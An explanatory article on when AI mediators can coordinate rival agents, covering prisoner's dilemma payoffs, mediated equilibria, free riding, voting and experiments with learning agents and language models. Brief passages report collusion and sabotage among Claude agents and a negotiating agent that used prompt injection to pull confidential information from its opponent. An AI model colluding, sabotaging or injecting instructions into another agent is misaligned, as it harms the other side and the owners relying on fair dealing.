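# When an AI mediator can be trusted to coordinate rival agents

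## Games, equilibria and what a mediator can do

A mediator is a third party that helps agents with conflicting interests reach an outcome they could not reach on their own. It may act for them, advise them or carry information between them, and they stay free to ignore it. A diplomat who travels between two governments at war is a mediator, and so is a navigation service that spreads its users over several roads to prevent a jam. The agents can be states, people or computer programs, and the mediator can be a program too. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can partly answer whether the agents should rely on a mediator. The answer also depends on how mediators behave in practice.

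### The prisoner's dilemma

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff for each player from every combination of actions. The payoff is a number that measures how much the player values the result. It includes everything the player cares about, so if a player would feel guilty about cheating a partner, the payoff from cheating is already lower to account for the guilt.

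In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each cell lists the first player's payoff, then the second player's.

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **First player defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests of cooperation between language models, uses the same numbers and describes cooperating as lowering a player's own payoff by 1 and raising the other player's by 2. If the other player cooperates, a player gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the other player defects, a player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is therefore a dominant action, one that gives a player a higher payoff than any alternative whatever the others do. Both players can work this out, so both defect and get 1 each,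 although they would get 2 each if both cooperated.

Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing only its own. A strategy is a plan for choosing actions, and it may include tossing a coin. If one player switches to cooperating while the other keeps defecting, the first player's payoff drops from 1 to 0. Both would gain by switching together, but neither can count on the other to do it. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player can get 3 by defecting while the other cooperates.

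Many games have no dominant action, and for these equilibrium is a more useful concept. Tennenholtz's *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* describes two users who must each pick a fast or a slow service, such as a communication line. A user alone on the fast line gets 6, and a user alone on the slow line gets 4. If they pick the same line, its speed halves, so they get 3 each on the fast one or 2 each on the slow one. Each user therefore does best on the line the other doesn't pick. The game has two equilibria in which neither user chooses at random, one for each way of splitting up, and the payoffs don't determine which user should get the fast line.

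Language models play the prisoner's dilemma much as the theory predicts. Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points and had it play single-round versions of this game and three related ones against another model. The models from 2025 defected nearly every time, whether or not they reasoned at length first. Only GPT-4o, from 2024, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The instruction to maximise points surely explains part of the defection, but an agent working for an owner will often have a similar instruction.

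### Three powers

MIT Sloan's *4 seats AI can occupy at the negotiating table* presents a scheme by negotiation researchers Jared Curhan and Jonathan Gratch. An AI system may sit in front of a party and bargain as its agent, beside or behind the party as a coach or a support, or between the parties. Only a system between the parties is a mediator, while an agent that bargains for one party is a player in the game.

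A mediator may have any of three powers. The first is to act for the agents. An agent delegates when it gives the mediator the right to choose its action, and the mediator can then make that choice depend on who else has delegated. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players choose at the same moment, so neither can make its cooperation conditional on the other's, but a mediator can do this for them. An outcome in which every agent delegates, and none gains by acting for itself, is a mediated equilibrium.

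A weaker mediator can only make recommendations. It tells each agent privately what to do, and the agent is free to disobey. Heller's *All-stage strong correlated equilibrium* studies players who receive such advice, sometimes over several stages. In the game with the two lines, a mediator could toss a coin to decide which user to send to the fast line and which to the slow one. The user sent to the slow line gets 4 and would get 3 by disobeying, while the user sent to the fast line gets 6 and would get 2. Both therefore obey, and they average 5 each over many tosses. A correlated equilibrium is a rule for drawing recommendations that every agent prefers to obey. Recommendations achieve nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, because a player told to cooperate still does better by defecting.

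The third power is to carry or supply information, which matters when one party knows something that its rival does not. For example, the seller of a used car knows that the engine burns oil, and the buyer knows the highest price she would pay. Each has a reason to hide or misstate this private information. The prisoner's dilemma has no private information, since both players can see the whole payoff table.

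Private information can prevent a deal even between parties who agree on what is fair. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models a seller and a buyer who each leave the bargaining to an AI agent. The two agents have different evidence about what the goods are worth to the buyer. Suppose both agents must split the gain from trade equally, and the goods cost the seller $40. The seller's agent thinks the buyer values them at $100, so it asks for $70. The buyer's agent thinks the value is $60, so it offers $50. Both agents followed the rule, but there is no sale, even though any price between $40 and $60 would have left both sides better off on either estimate. A mediator that knew which estimate was right could bring the two agents to a deal.

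Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) tested how language models bargain under incomplete information by running 15,000 negotiations between five leading models. Their simulator separates binding offers from ordinary messages. This distinction also matters for mediators, because a party can say anything in a message and a mediator may end up relaying bluffs.

### Arbitrators, contracts and commitment

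An arbitrator also stands between the parties, but it can enforce its decision. In the prisoner's dilemma, an arbitrator could order both players to cooperate and fine anyone who refuses. A fine of 2 would cut the lone defector's payoff from 3 to 1, so defecting would no longer be the better choice. A mediator cannot impose fines. According to Tennenholtz, it can neither design a new game nor force anyone to do anything, and must work through its reliability instead.

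A contract leaves the players to choose for themselves but changes the payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues treat it as payments between the players that depend on what they do. Suppose both players of the prisoner's dilemma sign a contract that whoever defects against a cooperator pays the cooperator 2. This payment lowers the lone defector's payoff from 3 to 1 and raises the cooperator's from 0 to 2. Each player now gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does, so cooperation is the dominant action.

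This device is powerful where it works, but somebody has to make the debtor pay, and the players need a currency that both of them value. Tewolde and colleagues note that players often lack such a currency. For example, the owner of a keepsake cannot transfer its sentimental value by handing it over.

Tennenholtz also counts a third party that promises payments from its own funds as a mediator, a case somewhere between the two. In the example of the fast and slow lines, the third party promises the first user 10 if both users end up on the fast line, and the second user 10 if both end up on the slow one. The first user now does better on the fast line whatever the second does (13 against 4, or 6 against 2), and the second does better on the slow line whatever the first does (4 against 3, or 12 against 6). They therefore use different lines, and the third party pays nothing because neither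 condition for payment is met. The promise works only because both users are sure that the third party would pay if a payment came due.

Such a promise is a commitment, which means being bound to a rule even when breaking it would later look better. Suppose a man on his way to a party gives his car keys to a friend, who agrees not to return them before morning. At midnight the man feels sober and wants to go home, and returning the keys seems kind. The arrangement is useful only if the friend still refuses.

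### What it means to trust a mediator

Much of the theory assumes that the mediator deserves trust. Tennenholtz's mediator is reliable by definition. Tewolde and colleagues work with public mediators, where the players know the mediator's full plan for every situation before they choose. A real mediator comes with no such guarantee, so a party deciding whether to rely on one needs to ask whether it knows enough, whether it is bound to its rule, whether it serves all parties alike, and whether the parties can check this.

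How much a mediator must know depends on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, it needs to know the payoffs and which players have delegated to it. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz's *Routing Mediators* studies how the information available to mediators that act for agents affects the outcomes they can sustain. Outside such models, mediators usually lack facts about the parties themselves. In *Project Swap* (2026), an experiment by Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, employees each talked to Claude for about five minutes about their reading tastes and then sent an agent to trade books for them. The agents' rankings of the books matched their owners' on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about their owners, and that the trading itself went well. The owners had good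 reason to be frank with their own agents, but a mediator between rivals cannot expect the same frankness.

Suppose both players of the prisoner's dilemma have delegated to a mediator that promised to cooperate for both. The mediator could then defect on behalf of one player, who would get 3 instead of 2 while the other got nothing. If the mediator can break its promise after both have delegated, a player who delegates is betting that the mediator won't defect against it.

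A mediator that always follows its rule can still be unfair. For example, the rule could be that the first player always cooperates and the second always defects. A first player who understood this would not delegate, because it can guarantee itself a payoff of at least 1 by defecting on its own. A smaller bias is harder to notice and to refuse. A mediator that set every price a dollar or two in the seller's favour could still leave each buyer better off than with no deal.

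The remaining option is checking, and its usefulness depends on what the evidence covers. Xie separates proof of the information an agent received from proof of the rule it followed. Evidence that the seller's agent received a high estimate can justify a high price, and evidence that it followed a restrained pricing rule can reassure a buyer who fears being overcharged. In Xie's model, verification saves a trade only if it covers the point in dispute. The same should hold for a mediator, because proof that it ran the agreed program would not show that the facts it was given were true.

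### AI agents that already bargain

These questions have become practical because AI agents have begun to make deals for different owners. The clearest example is Anthropic's *Project Deal*, published on 24 April 2026. For a week in December 2025, Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office. Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy or sell and at what price. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals without asking their owners. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met afterwards to hand over the goods.

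Anthropic also ran three copies of the market in which the deals did not count, and in two of them it gave some people a weaker model. The stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price in the market was $12. The stronger model sold a broken folding bike for $65, while the weaker model sold it for $38, with the same buyer and seller. Yet people rated the two models' deals almost equally fair, at 4.05 for the stronger model and 4.06 for the weaker, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both sides.

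This was a small trial among volunteers from a single company, and it had no mediator. But if people cannot tell from the result that their own agent did badly, they are unlikely to notice a mediator that slightly favours the other side.

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* reported coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments with groups of Claude agents. The company thinks interactions between agents could plausibly outnumber those involving people before anyone understands what makes agent interactions go well.

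The rules for such dealings are still at an early stage. Anthropic has been asking law firms how lawyers protect a client's interests while also reaching a fair result, according to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of a *Financial Times* report from October. It is also working out how often an agent should consult its user and how suspicious it should be of the other side's agent. Some suspicion seems warranted, since the article describes an agent that tried to extract confidential information from its opponent by prompt injection, planting text that the other model would take as an instruction. This happened in one of more than 180,000 negotiations that Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran between AI agents.

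## Mediators that act for agents who delegate to them

The game theorists Monderer and Tennenholtz worked out what a mediator can achieve when agents let it choose their actions. In their model, which Tennenholtz summarises, the mediator first publishes a plan for every group of agents that might delegate. With three agents there are seven groups: all three, each of the three pairs, and each agent alone. Each agent then either delegates or picks its own action, without knowing what the others are doing. The mediator sees who has delegated and acts for them according to the plan for that group. The result is always a combination of actions that the agents could have played in the original game, with the same payoffs.

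Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues, in *Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games*, give a formal version in terms of costs, which is easy to restate in payoffs. Let P(all) be what the mediator plays when everyone delegates, and P(all but i) what it plays when everyone except agent i does. Either may include a random draw. If uᵢ is agent i's average payoff, the plan gives a mediated equilibrium when

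uᵢ(P(all)) ≥ uᵢ(aᵢ, P(all but i)) for every agent i and every action aᵢ.

The left side is what agent i gets when everyone delegates, and the right side is what it gets by staying out and playing aᵢ while the mediator acts for the rest.

If everyone delegates, the mediator never has to play P(all but i), so it can choose that part of the plan purely as a deterrent. The strongest deterrent leaves agent i with the least, even after agent i has picked its best reply. Writing D for any joint action of the other agents, random or not, that worst payoff is

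vᵢ = min over D of ( max over aᵢ of uᵢ(aᵢ, D) ).

A mediator that sees only who has delegated can support an outcome exactly when the outcome gives every agent i at least vᵢ. An agent offered less would do better on its own, whatever the mediator threatened.

Such a mediator can also do anything that a mediator limited to making recommendations can do. It draws the same recommendations and carries them out itself. If one agent does not delegate, it still carries out the recommendations for the others. Davis and colleagues therefore place mediators between an adviser and a dictator.

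### The prisoner's dilemma with a mediator

Suppose the mediator will cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. With the payoffs used earlier, each player now has three options.

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects | Second player delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **First player defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
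| **First player delegates** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the second player cooperates, the first gets 3 by either delegating or defecting. If the second player defects, delegating and defecting both give 1. If the second player delegates, delegating gives 2 and defecting gives only 1. Cooperating without the mediator is worse than delegating in all three cases. Delegating is therefore weakly dominant, meaning it never does worse than another option and sometimes does better. When both players delegate, each gets 2.

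The mediator's plan for a lone delegator is mainly what protects that player from exploitation. If the mediator cooperated for anyone who delegated, delegating would be the same as cooperating, and the other player could get 3 by defecting.

Mutual defection without the mediator is still an equilibrium, because a player whose opponent defects gets 1 whether it defects or delegates. This equilibrium is rather fragile, since the player would also lose nothing by switching to delegation.

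### Free riding among three players

With more players, the mediator has to decide what to do when some delegate and others don't. Tewolde and colleagues use a public goods game with three players. Each player has one unit, which it can keep or contribute to a common pot, and each contributed unit gives every player 0.5. A player who contributes therefore loses 0.5 on balance, while the three players together receive 1.5 from the contribution.

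| Number who contribute | Each contributor gets | Each player who keeps its unit gets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | – |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 | – | 1 |

Each player does better by keeping its unit whatever the others do, so without a mediator everyone gets 1. A forgiving mediator contributes for its clients whenever at least two players delegate. If all three delegate, each gets 1.5. But one of them can stay out, keep its unit and get 2, because the mediator still contributes for the other two, who get 1 each. If one of those two also left, the mediator would keep the last client's unit and everyone would get 1. Neither gains by leaving, so the game can settle with two contributors and a free rider.

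The mediator can prevent this with a stricter plan, contributing only if all three players delegate and otherwise keeping every client's unit. A player who leaves then gets at most 1 instead of 1.5, so nobody wants to leave.

With these numbers, the strict plan doesn't hurt the remaining clients, who get 1 whether or not the mediator contributes for them. Usually, carrying out a threat does hurt them. Suppose each unit in the pot gives every player 0.6. If the third player left and the other two still contributed, they would get 1.2 each, but the strict mediator holds them to 1. Both clients would then want it to relent, and if the third player expects it to relent, the third player will leave. The mediator must therefore be committed to its plan, even when carrying it out hurts the people who trusted it.

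### Which outcomes a mediator can support

The same construction works far beyond these two games. Tewolde and colleagues state a general theorem: if a game has an equilibrium, and some other combination of actions would make every player strictly better off, a mediator can support the better payoffs in equilibrium. This holds even if the better combination was unstable in the original game. The theorem also covers contracts, and it covers repeated play and detailed reputation records as long as another round is likely enough.

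The proof uses a mediator that plays the better combination if everyone delegates. If anyone stays out, it plays the old equilibrium for those who delegated. A player who alone stays out therefore faces opponents who are all playing the old equilibrium, and by definition it can't do better than play its own part in that equilibrium. That gives it the old payoff, which is lower than what it gets by delegating. The full proof also has to cover how the players choose a mediator, because Tewolde and colleagues let them propose and vote on plans first.

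One of their games, the traveler's dilemma, shows how much delegation can achieve. Two players each name a price from 2 to 5, and both receive the lower price. If the prices differ, the player who named the lower one also gets a bonus of 2, and the other pays a penalty of 2. If both name 5, they get 5 each, but either could name 4 and get 6. Players can also gain by undercutting a shared price of 4 or 3, so rational players end up at 2. A mediator can name 5 for both players if both delegate, and 2 for a lone delegator. A player who stays out while the other delegates then gets 2 at best, so both delegate and get 5.

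Playing the old equilibrium is often a milder threat than the worst one available. *Group Dominant Strategies*, by Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, gives payoffs for the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets -1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, both get -10. A mediator could support mutual swerving by threatening to drive on against any driver who doesn't delegate to it. That driver would then get -1 at best, but if they drove on anyway, the mediator's client would also get -10.

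Chicken also has an equilibrium in which each driver swerves at random nine times out of ten, and both average -0.1. The mediator can use this as its threat. A driver who stays out then averages -0.1 whether they swerve or drive on, which is still worse than 0. If the outsider drives on, the client averages -1.9, a much smaller loss than -10. If it is uncertain whether everyone will delegate, the mediator should probably use this milder threat.

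The theorem guarantees that a good equilibrium exists, but Tewolde and colleagues point out that it does not exclude bad ones. In their games, universal defection remains an equilibrium under all the mechanisms they study. For mediators, the reason applies beyond these games. If everyone else ignores the mediator and plays the old equilibrium, a player who delegates alone ends up playing some action from the original game, and no such action does better against the others than the player's own equilibrium strategy. A better plan cannot fix this, so the players must somehow come to expect that the others will delegate.

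### Groups that leave together

A mediated equilibrium guarantees only that no single agent gains by leaving. Two or more agents might still agree to leave together. Monderer and Tennenholtz therefore focus on the strong mediated equilibrium, in which no group of agents can all gain by leaving together.

The prisoner's dilemma with a mediator passes this test, because no combination of actions gives both players more than 2. So does the public goods game under the strict plan. If two players leave, the mediator keeps the third player's unit, and the pair can average no more than 1. If all three leave, they cannot average more than the 1.5 they already have.

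The general results mostly concern symmetric games, in which all players have the same options and swapping two players' choices swaps their payoffs. A game is balanced if the total payoff can be shared so that no group of players could do better by acting alone. Tennenholtz reports that every balanced symmetric game has a strong mediated equilibrium with the highest possible total payoff.

Monderer and Tennenholtz show that a mediator can still protect against small groups in games that aren't balanced. In a symmetric game with n players, a mediator can reach the highest total payoff and withstand joint deviations by any group of up to k players, provided that n is a multiple of k! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k). This guarantee requires an even number of players for pairs, a multiple of 6 for groups of up to three, and a multiple of 24 for groups of up to four. When n is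 not a multiple of k!, a mediator can do this in some symmetric games but not in others. Tennenholtz notes that the Israeli parliament has 120 members, which is 5!, so a mediator could withstand groups of up to five in any symmetric game its members played. The members cannot hand over their votes, but they could commit to following the mediator's algorithm.

Symmetry helps because the mediator can draw lots for the unpleasant roles. In an example from Davis and colleagues, several jobs must each run on one of two machines. To use simple numbers, suppose there are ten jobs. The slow machine always takes 1.1 minutes, while the fast one takes no time for up to nine jobs and 1 minute for all ten. The fast machine is better for each job whatever the others do, so all ten use it and wait 1 minute each. Recommendations can't help because nobody would follow one to use the slow machine.

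A mediator acting for all ten owners can pick one job at random for the slow machine and send the other nine to the fast one. Each job then waits 0.11 minutes on average, and the total wait falls from 10 minutes to 1.1, the lowest possible. If one owner doesn't delegate, the mediator sends the other nine jobs to the fast machine, and that owner's job waits at least a minute on either machine.

Drawing lots works less well when the players differ. Davis and colleagues also study two jobs of sizes 1 and about 2.41, on machines whose delay grows with their load. The delay equals the load on the fast machine and is about 3.83 times the load on the slow one. The arrangement with the lowest total delay, weighted by job size, puts the small job alone on the slow machine, where it waits 3.83. But its owner could choose the fast machine instead, where the job would wait at most 3.41 even if it shared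 with the large job, so the owner would refuse to delegate.

The mediator could compensate the small job by sometimes moving the large one to the slow machine instead, but this is so inefficient that it cancels the whole gain. The best mediated equilibrium is about 21% worse than the best arrangement, and Davis and colleagues prove that this is the worst case for two jobs when delay is proportional to load. For other kinds of delay, there are games with unequal jobs in which the best mediated equilibrium is no better than the best ordinary one, even though everyone knows all the payoffs and trusts the mediator completely.

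### What the mediator can see

The mediators described so far observe who delegates but not what the outsiders do. Some mediators can also observe outsiders' actions. For example, a router in a computer network handles everyone's messages, including those of users who choose their own routes. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz use the term "routing mediator" for a mediator that acts for its clients under a conditional contract. The contract can depend on the outsiders' actions if the mediator observes them.

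A mediator can deter outsiders more strongly if it sees their actions before choosing its client's. Suppose an outsider and the client each take one of two roads, and the outsider gets 1 if they take the same road and 0 otherwise. If the mediator can't see the outsider's choice, its best option is to pick the client's road by coin toss, which gives the outsider 0.5 on average. If it can see the choice, it sends the client down the other road and the outsider gets 0.

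An informed mediator can also protect clients better. Suppose two players each choose A or B and get 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The mediator can play A for both if both delegate, and copy the other player's choice if only one does. A client then always gets 1. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz describe this as an equilibrium in group dominant strategies, meaning that no group can do better for all its members by refusing to delegate, whatever everyone else does. The prisoner's dilemma with a mediator has the same property.

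The mediator in chicken can't meet this demanding standard, which requires it to always play the best reply for its clients. If one driver stays out and drives on, the other's best reply is to swerve, so either driver can get 1 by staying out. No outcome gives both drivers 1, so at least one would do better to stay out. Threatening to drive on would keep both in, but it would expose a client to a payoff of -10. In some games, then, a mediator can't both deter agents from staying out and look after its clients.

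A mediator that sees only who delegated is even weaker by this standard. With two players, it succeeds only if each player has a weakly dominant action in the original game. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz conclude that the prisoner's dilemma is, in a sense, the only two-player game where such a mediator succeeds.

Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz fill the gap with money, combining an informed routing mediator with the kind of credible promise of payment that kept the two users on separate lines. In chicken, the mediator could threaten to drive on against a driver who doesn't delegate, and promise its client 11 if that happens. A client who crashes then ends up with 1, the highest payoff in the original game, so delegating is safe whatever the other driver does. When both drivers delegate, the mediator pays nothing.

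The combination can support, at no cost, the outcome that is best for the worst-off player in every game where players have the same options and those who choose the same action get the same payoff. In *Routing Mediators*, Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz show that one natural class of these mediators can support fair and efficient outcomes without payments in a very wide range of games, though under a less demanding test of stability.

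### Voting through a mediator

What the mediator sees also matters in elections. A theorem by Gibbard and Satterthwaite shows that when there are at least three options, every voting rule except dictatorship sometimes rewards a voter for lying about its preferences. Peleg and Procaccia, in *Mediators and Truthful Voting*, ask whether a mediator could make it in voters' interest to be honest.

One of their examples has two voters and three options, which could be cities for a meeting. The first voter prefers Berlin, then Athens, then Cairo. The second prefers Athens, then Berlin, then Cairo. After both submit a ranking, the rule strikes out the first voter's last choice, then whichever remaining option the second voter ranks lower. If both are honest, the rule strikes out Cairo, then Berlin, and Athens wins. But if the first voter falsely ranks Athens last, the rule strikes out Athens, then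 Cairo, and Berlin wins.

A mediator can remove this temptation. If the first voter doesn't delegate, the mediator submits a different ranking for the second voter: Athens, Cairo, Berlin. Striking Athens then leads to Cairo, the first voter's least favourite city, and striking either other city leads to Athens. Berlin can no longer win, so the first voter gains nothing by lying. The threat also hurts the second voter, who likes Cairo least too.

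Peleg and Procaccia prove that this works for a whole family of rules based on vetoes, even when groups of voters lie together. It fails for plurality voting. Suppose two of five voters put option A first, while the other three have three different favourites and all put A last. A wins with two votes. If the three instead agree to vote for the same option, they outvote the other two, whatever the mediator threatens to do.

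They also characterise which results a mediator can protect. A result is safe if no group of voters has both the power and the wish to overturn it, but the relevant kind of power depends on what the mediator sees. If it sees how the outsiders vote before it acts, they need votes that guarantee them something better however it responds. If it sees only who has left, it must fix its response in advance, and the outsiders need only have, for each possible response, votes that get them something better. That is easier, so this mediator can protect fewer results.

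We can use the characterisation to check whether the wanted result is stable, but the same election may have other mediated equilibria with worse results. In *Implementation by Mediated Equilibrium* (2007), Peleg and Procaccia study the stricter problem of designing rules under which the equilibrium results are exactly the desirable ones. They fully characterise the voting goals that can be achieved this way when the equilibria must also withstand deviations by groups, and show that some important goals can be achieved only with a mediator.

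All of this requires the mediator to know the voters' true preferences, including which result each of them would hate. Peleg and Procaccia accept this objection, but reply that committees often discuss a question before voting on it and that large elections have polls. They also reply that the theorem about lying assumes voters know each other's preferences, so in their view the problem and the solution require the same information. The second reply is fair as a point about the theorem, but it doesn't help a mediator between rivals who hide their preferences.

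### Punishing outsiders or only helping clients

A mediator's threats seem harmless in equilibrium because it never carries them out. McAleer, Dennis and colleagues (2021) argue in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* that in practice some agent will usually not delegate, by mistake or while still learning the game. Their Punishing Mediator maximises the total payoff if everyone delegates, and otherwise uses the agents who did delegate to hurt the rest as much as possible. If one diner on a restaurant booking platform insisted on choosing for himself, the mediator would send everyone else to the same restaurant. He might not get a table, and most of the others wouldn't either. In their simulations of larger games, learning agents mostly declined to delegate to this mediator.

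Their alternative, the Pareto Mediator, makes no threats. Each agent submits an action and chooses whether to delegate. If at least two delegate, the mediator calculates what each would get if everyone played their submitted actions. It then looks for actions for the delegating agents that maximize their total payoff without leaving any of them worse off. Agents that don't delegate keep their submitted actions.

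Suppose both players in a prisoner's dilemma submit "defect" and delegate. Their fallback payoff is 1 each, but the mediator has both cooperate, which gives them 2 each. A player who submits "defect" without delegating gets only 1. A player who submits "cooperate" and delegates gets 0, because the mediator can't reduce the other player's payoff of 3. So neither player gains by switching alone, and they can't both gain by switching together. Mutual defection without delegation is also an equilibrium, because one player delegating alone changes nothing.

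McAleer and colleagues prove two propositions about two-player games. The first is that submitting an action and delegating is never worse than playing that action directly. If the other player doesn't delegate, the outcome is the same, and if it does, the mediator guarantees each player at least the payoff from the submitted actions. The second is that if both players delegate in an equilibrium where neither randomises, their total payoff is at least as high as in any equilibrium of the original game where neither randomises.

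The first guarantee fails with three players. In the public goods game where each unit contributed gives everyone 0.6, suppose all three players submit "keep". If all delegate, the Pareto Mediator contributes for all of them and each gets 1.8. If one stays out, the mediator still contributes for the other two, because that raises their payoffs from 1 to 1.2. The outsider gets 2.2, whereas it would have got 1 under the strict plan. Because the Pareto Mediator doesn't punish anyone, it encourages the same free riding as the forgiving mediator did.

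The Pareto Mediator's guarantee also covers only its clients. It isn't designed to harm outsiders, but it can do so as a side effect of helping clients. Suppose each of three players has one unit to keep or contribute, and each contributed unit gives every player only 0.4. All three submit "contribute", and two of them delegate. The mediator does best for its clients by keeping both their units, which raises each client's payoff from 1.2 to 1.4 and lowers the outsider's from 1.2 to 0.4.

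The Punishing Mediator has to know every agent's payoffs, including those of agents who refuse to delegate to it, because it must find what hurts them. An agent that hides its preferences may therefore escape punishment. The Pareto Mediator has to know only its clients' payoffs, though it must see everyone's actions to work out the fallback. It is therefore the more realistic design for a mediator among strangers, but it cannot stop free riders.

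The mediator's guarantee is only as reliable as its information about the clients. A booking platform has public ratings but not each diner's private tastes, so it may move a vegetarian to a popular steakhouse and count this as an improvement. McAleer and colleagues' remedy is to let clients leave. Diners who find that the platform misjudges them can stop delegating and keep their own bookings, and if everyone does so, the result is the same as without a mediator.

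## Experiments with delegation among AI agents

Researchers can calculate which mediators agents have reason to use, but actual agents may not work this out, or may not learn it in time. Researchers first studied whether agents do so using programs that learn by trial and error, and began studying language models in 2026.

### Learning agents from 2021 to 2023

The early experiments used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and gradually favours those that earn a high reward. McAleer and colleagues used agents trained this way to compare their Pareto Mediator with the Punishing Mediator.

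The most complex game McAleer and colleagues used was Cleanup, in which two agents earn rewards by eating apples. Waste builds up in a river and slows the growth of the apples, but an agent that cleans the river loses time for eating. Either agent can also fire a beam that lowers the other's reward. At the start of each episode, an agent could delegate all its remaining moves to a mediator. If both agents delegated, both types of mediator played a cooperative policy that the researchers had trained in advance to maximise the total reward. If only one delegated, the Pareto Mediator let both agents play as usual, while the Punishing Mediator used the agent that had delegated to minimise the other's reward.

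The agents learned to delegate to the Pareto Mediator every time, and even the worse-off agent then earned much more than without a mediator. They never learned to delegate to the Punishing Mediator. When one agent tried delegating, the other usually wasn't, and both ended up with low rewards. Both mediators offered the same reward when the agents delegated together, but the agents learned to do so only when delegating alone didn't lower their rewards.

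McAleer and colleagues also simulated diners booking tables at 300 restaurants, using ratings from Yelp. When the ratings matched the diners' tastes, the Pareto Mediator did nearly as well as a central planner that assigned every table. When private tastes outweighed the ratings, it did much better than the planner, because diners could keep their own bookings.

Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained the mediator and the agents together. Their naive mediator simply maximised the total reward of its clients. Their constrained mediator also took account of each agent's reasons to delegate or stay out. When it chose an action for client i, it maximised

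(total reward of all clients) + λᵢ × (reward of client i) − Σⱼ μⱼ × (reward of outsider j).

During training, the weight λᵢ rose if client i would have done better as an outsider, and the weight μⱼ rose if outsider j did better than it would have as a client.

The naive mediator worked well in the prisoner's dilemma, where both agents delegated about 96% of the time. In a three-player public goods game, only about two in three agents delegated on average, because an agent could gain by free riding. Each contributed unit gave every player two-thirds of a unit, so each player got 2 units if all three contributed. But if the mediator contributed for two clients, the third player could keep its own unit and get 2.33.

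A mediator can remove this temptation even if it sometimes contributes for two clients. If it contributes for them 75% of the time, the outsider averages 1 + 0.75 × 4/3 = 2, no more than it would get by delegating. The constrained mediator wasn't given this number, but it learned to contribute 77% of the time. The agents then delegated 92% of the time and achieved 89% of the possible gain, compared with 65% under the naive mediator. With 10 or 25 players, the constrained mediator achieved over 80% of the gain and the naive one almost none.

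A mediator can also ask too much of one agent. In a variant of the prisoner's dilemma, the second agent could sacrifice its own payoff, getting 0 while the first agent got 5. The naive mediator usually chose the sacrifice because 5 is more than the total of 4 from mutual cooperation, and the second agent learned never to delegate. The constrained mediator chose mutual cooperation about 60% of the time and the sacrifice about 40%. The second agent then averaged 1.2, slightly more than the 1 it would get from mutual defection, and delegated 98% of the time.

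The length of the commitment also affected delegation. In a game with two rounds, mutual cooperation gave the first agent -1 in the first round and 2 in the second, while mutual defection gave 0 in both. When the agents could decide again each round, the first agent delegated in the first round only 1% of the time. When one decision covered both rounds, it delegated 99% of the time, since it could expect a total of 1. A mediator that binds its clients for longer can therefore ask them to accept a temporary loss, if they trust it to deliver the later gain.

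### Six language models and four games

Tewolde and colleagues were the first to test this kind of mediation with language models. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, the small open model Qwen3-30B, and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one that reasons before answering and one that doesn't. Each model played against every combination of models, itself included, and the researchers ran each match three times. The study covers more than 50,000 decisions.

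The models played the prisoner's dilemma, the traveler's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, and a trust game. In the trust game, an investor who has already put $1 into a business decides whether to add another $4. The business multiplies the investment by four, and its owner decides, without seeing the investor's choice, whether to share the proceeds equally. If the investor adds the money and the owner shares, each gets $10. But the owner could keep all $20, so a rational investor adds nothing and both end up with $4.

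In the mediation tests, each model first proposed a plan for what the mediator would play, depending on how many clients it had. The mediator had to play the same action for every client. The models then voted for as many plans as they liked. The plan with the most votes won, and ties were broken at random. Finally, each model saw the winning plan and decided whether to delegate to the mediator or play for itself. The prompts replaced action names like "cooperate" with neutral labels, which made it harder for the models to recite a familiar answer.

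Tewolde and colleagues compared mediation with contracts, repetition and reputation. Under repetition, the same players meet again and remember recent rounds. Under reputation, players change partners but can see how each partner has behaved. The table scales average payoffs so that 0 is what players get if all defect and 1 is what they get if all cooperate. The last column gives the result after better-scoring models had displaced the others.

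| | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Public goods | Average | After displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Reputation** | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.32 | – |
| **Repetition** | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Mediation** | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contracts** | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

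Mediation raised the average from 0.07 to 0.70. Contracts reached 0.80, but nearly all of their lead came from the public goods game. In the other three games, the two mechanisms were within 0.05 of each other.

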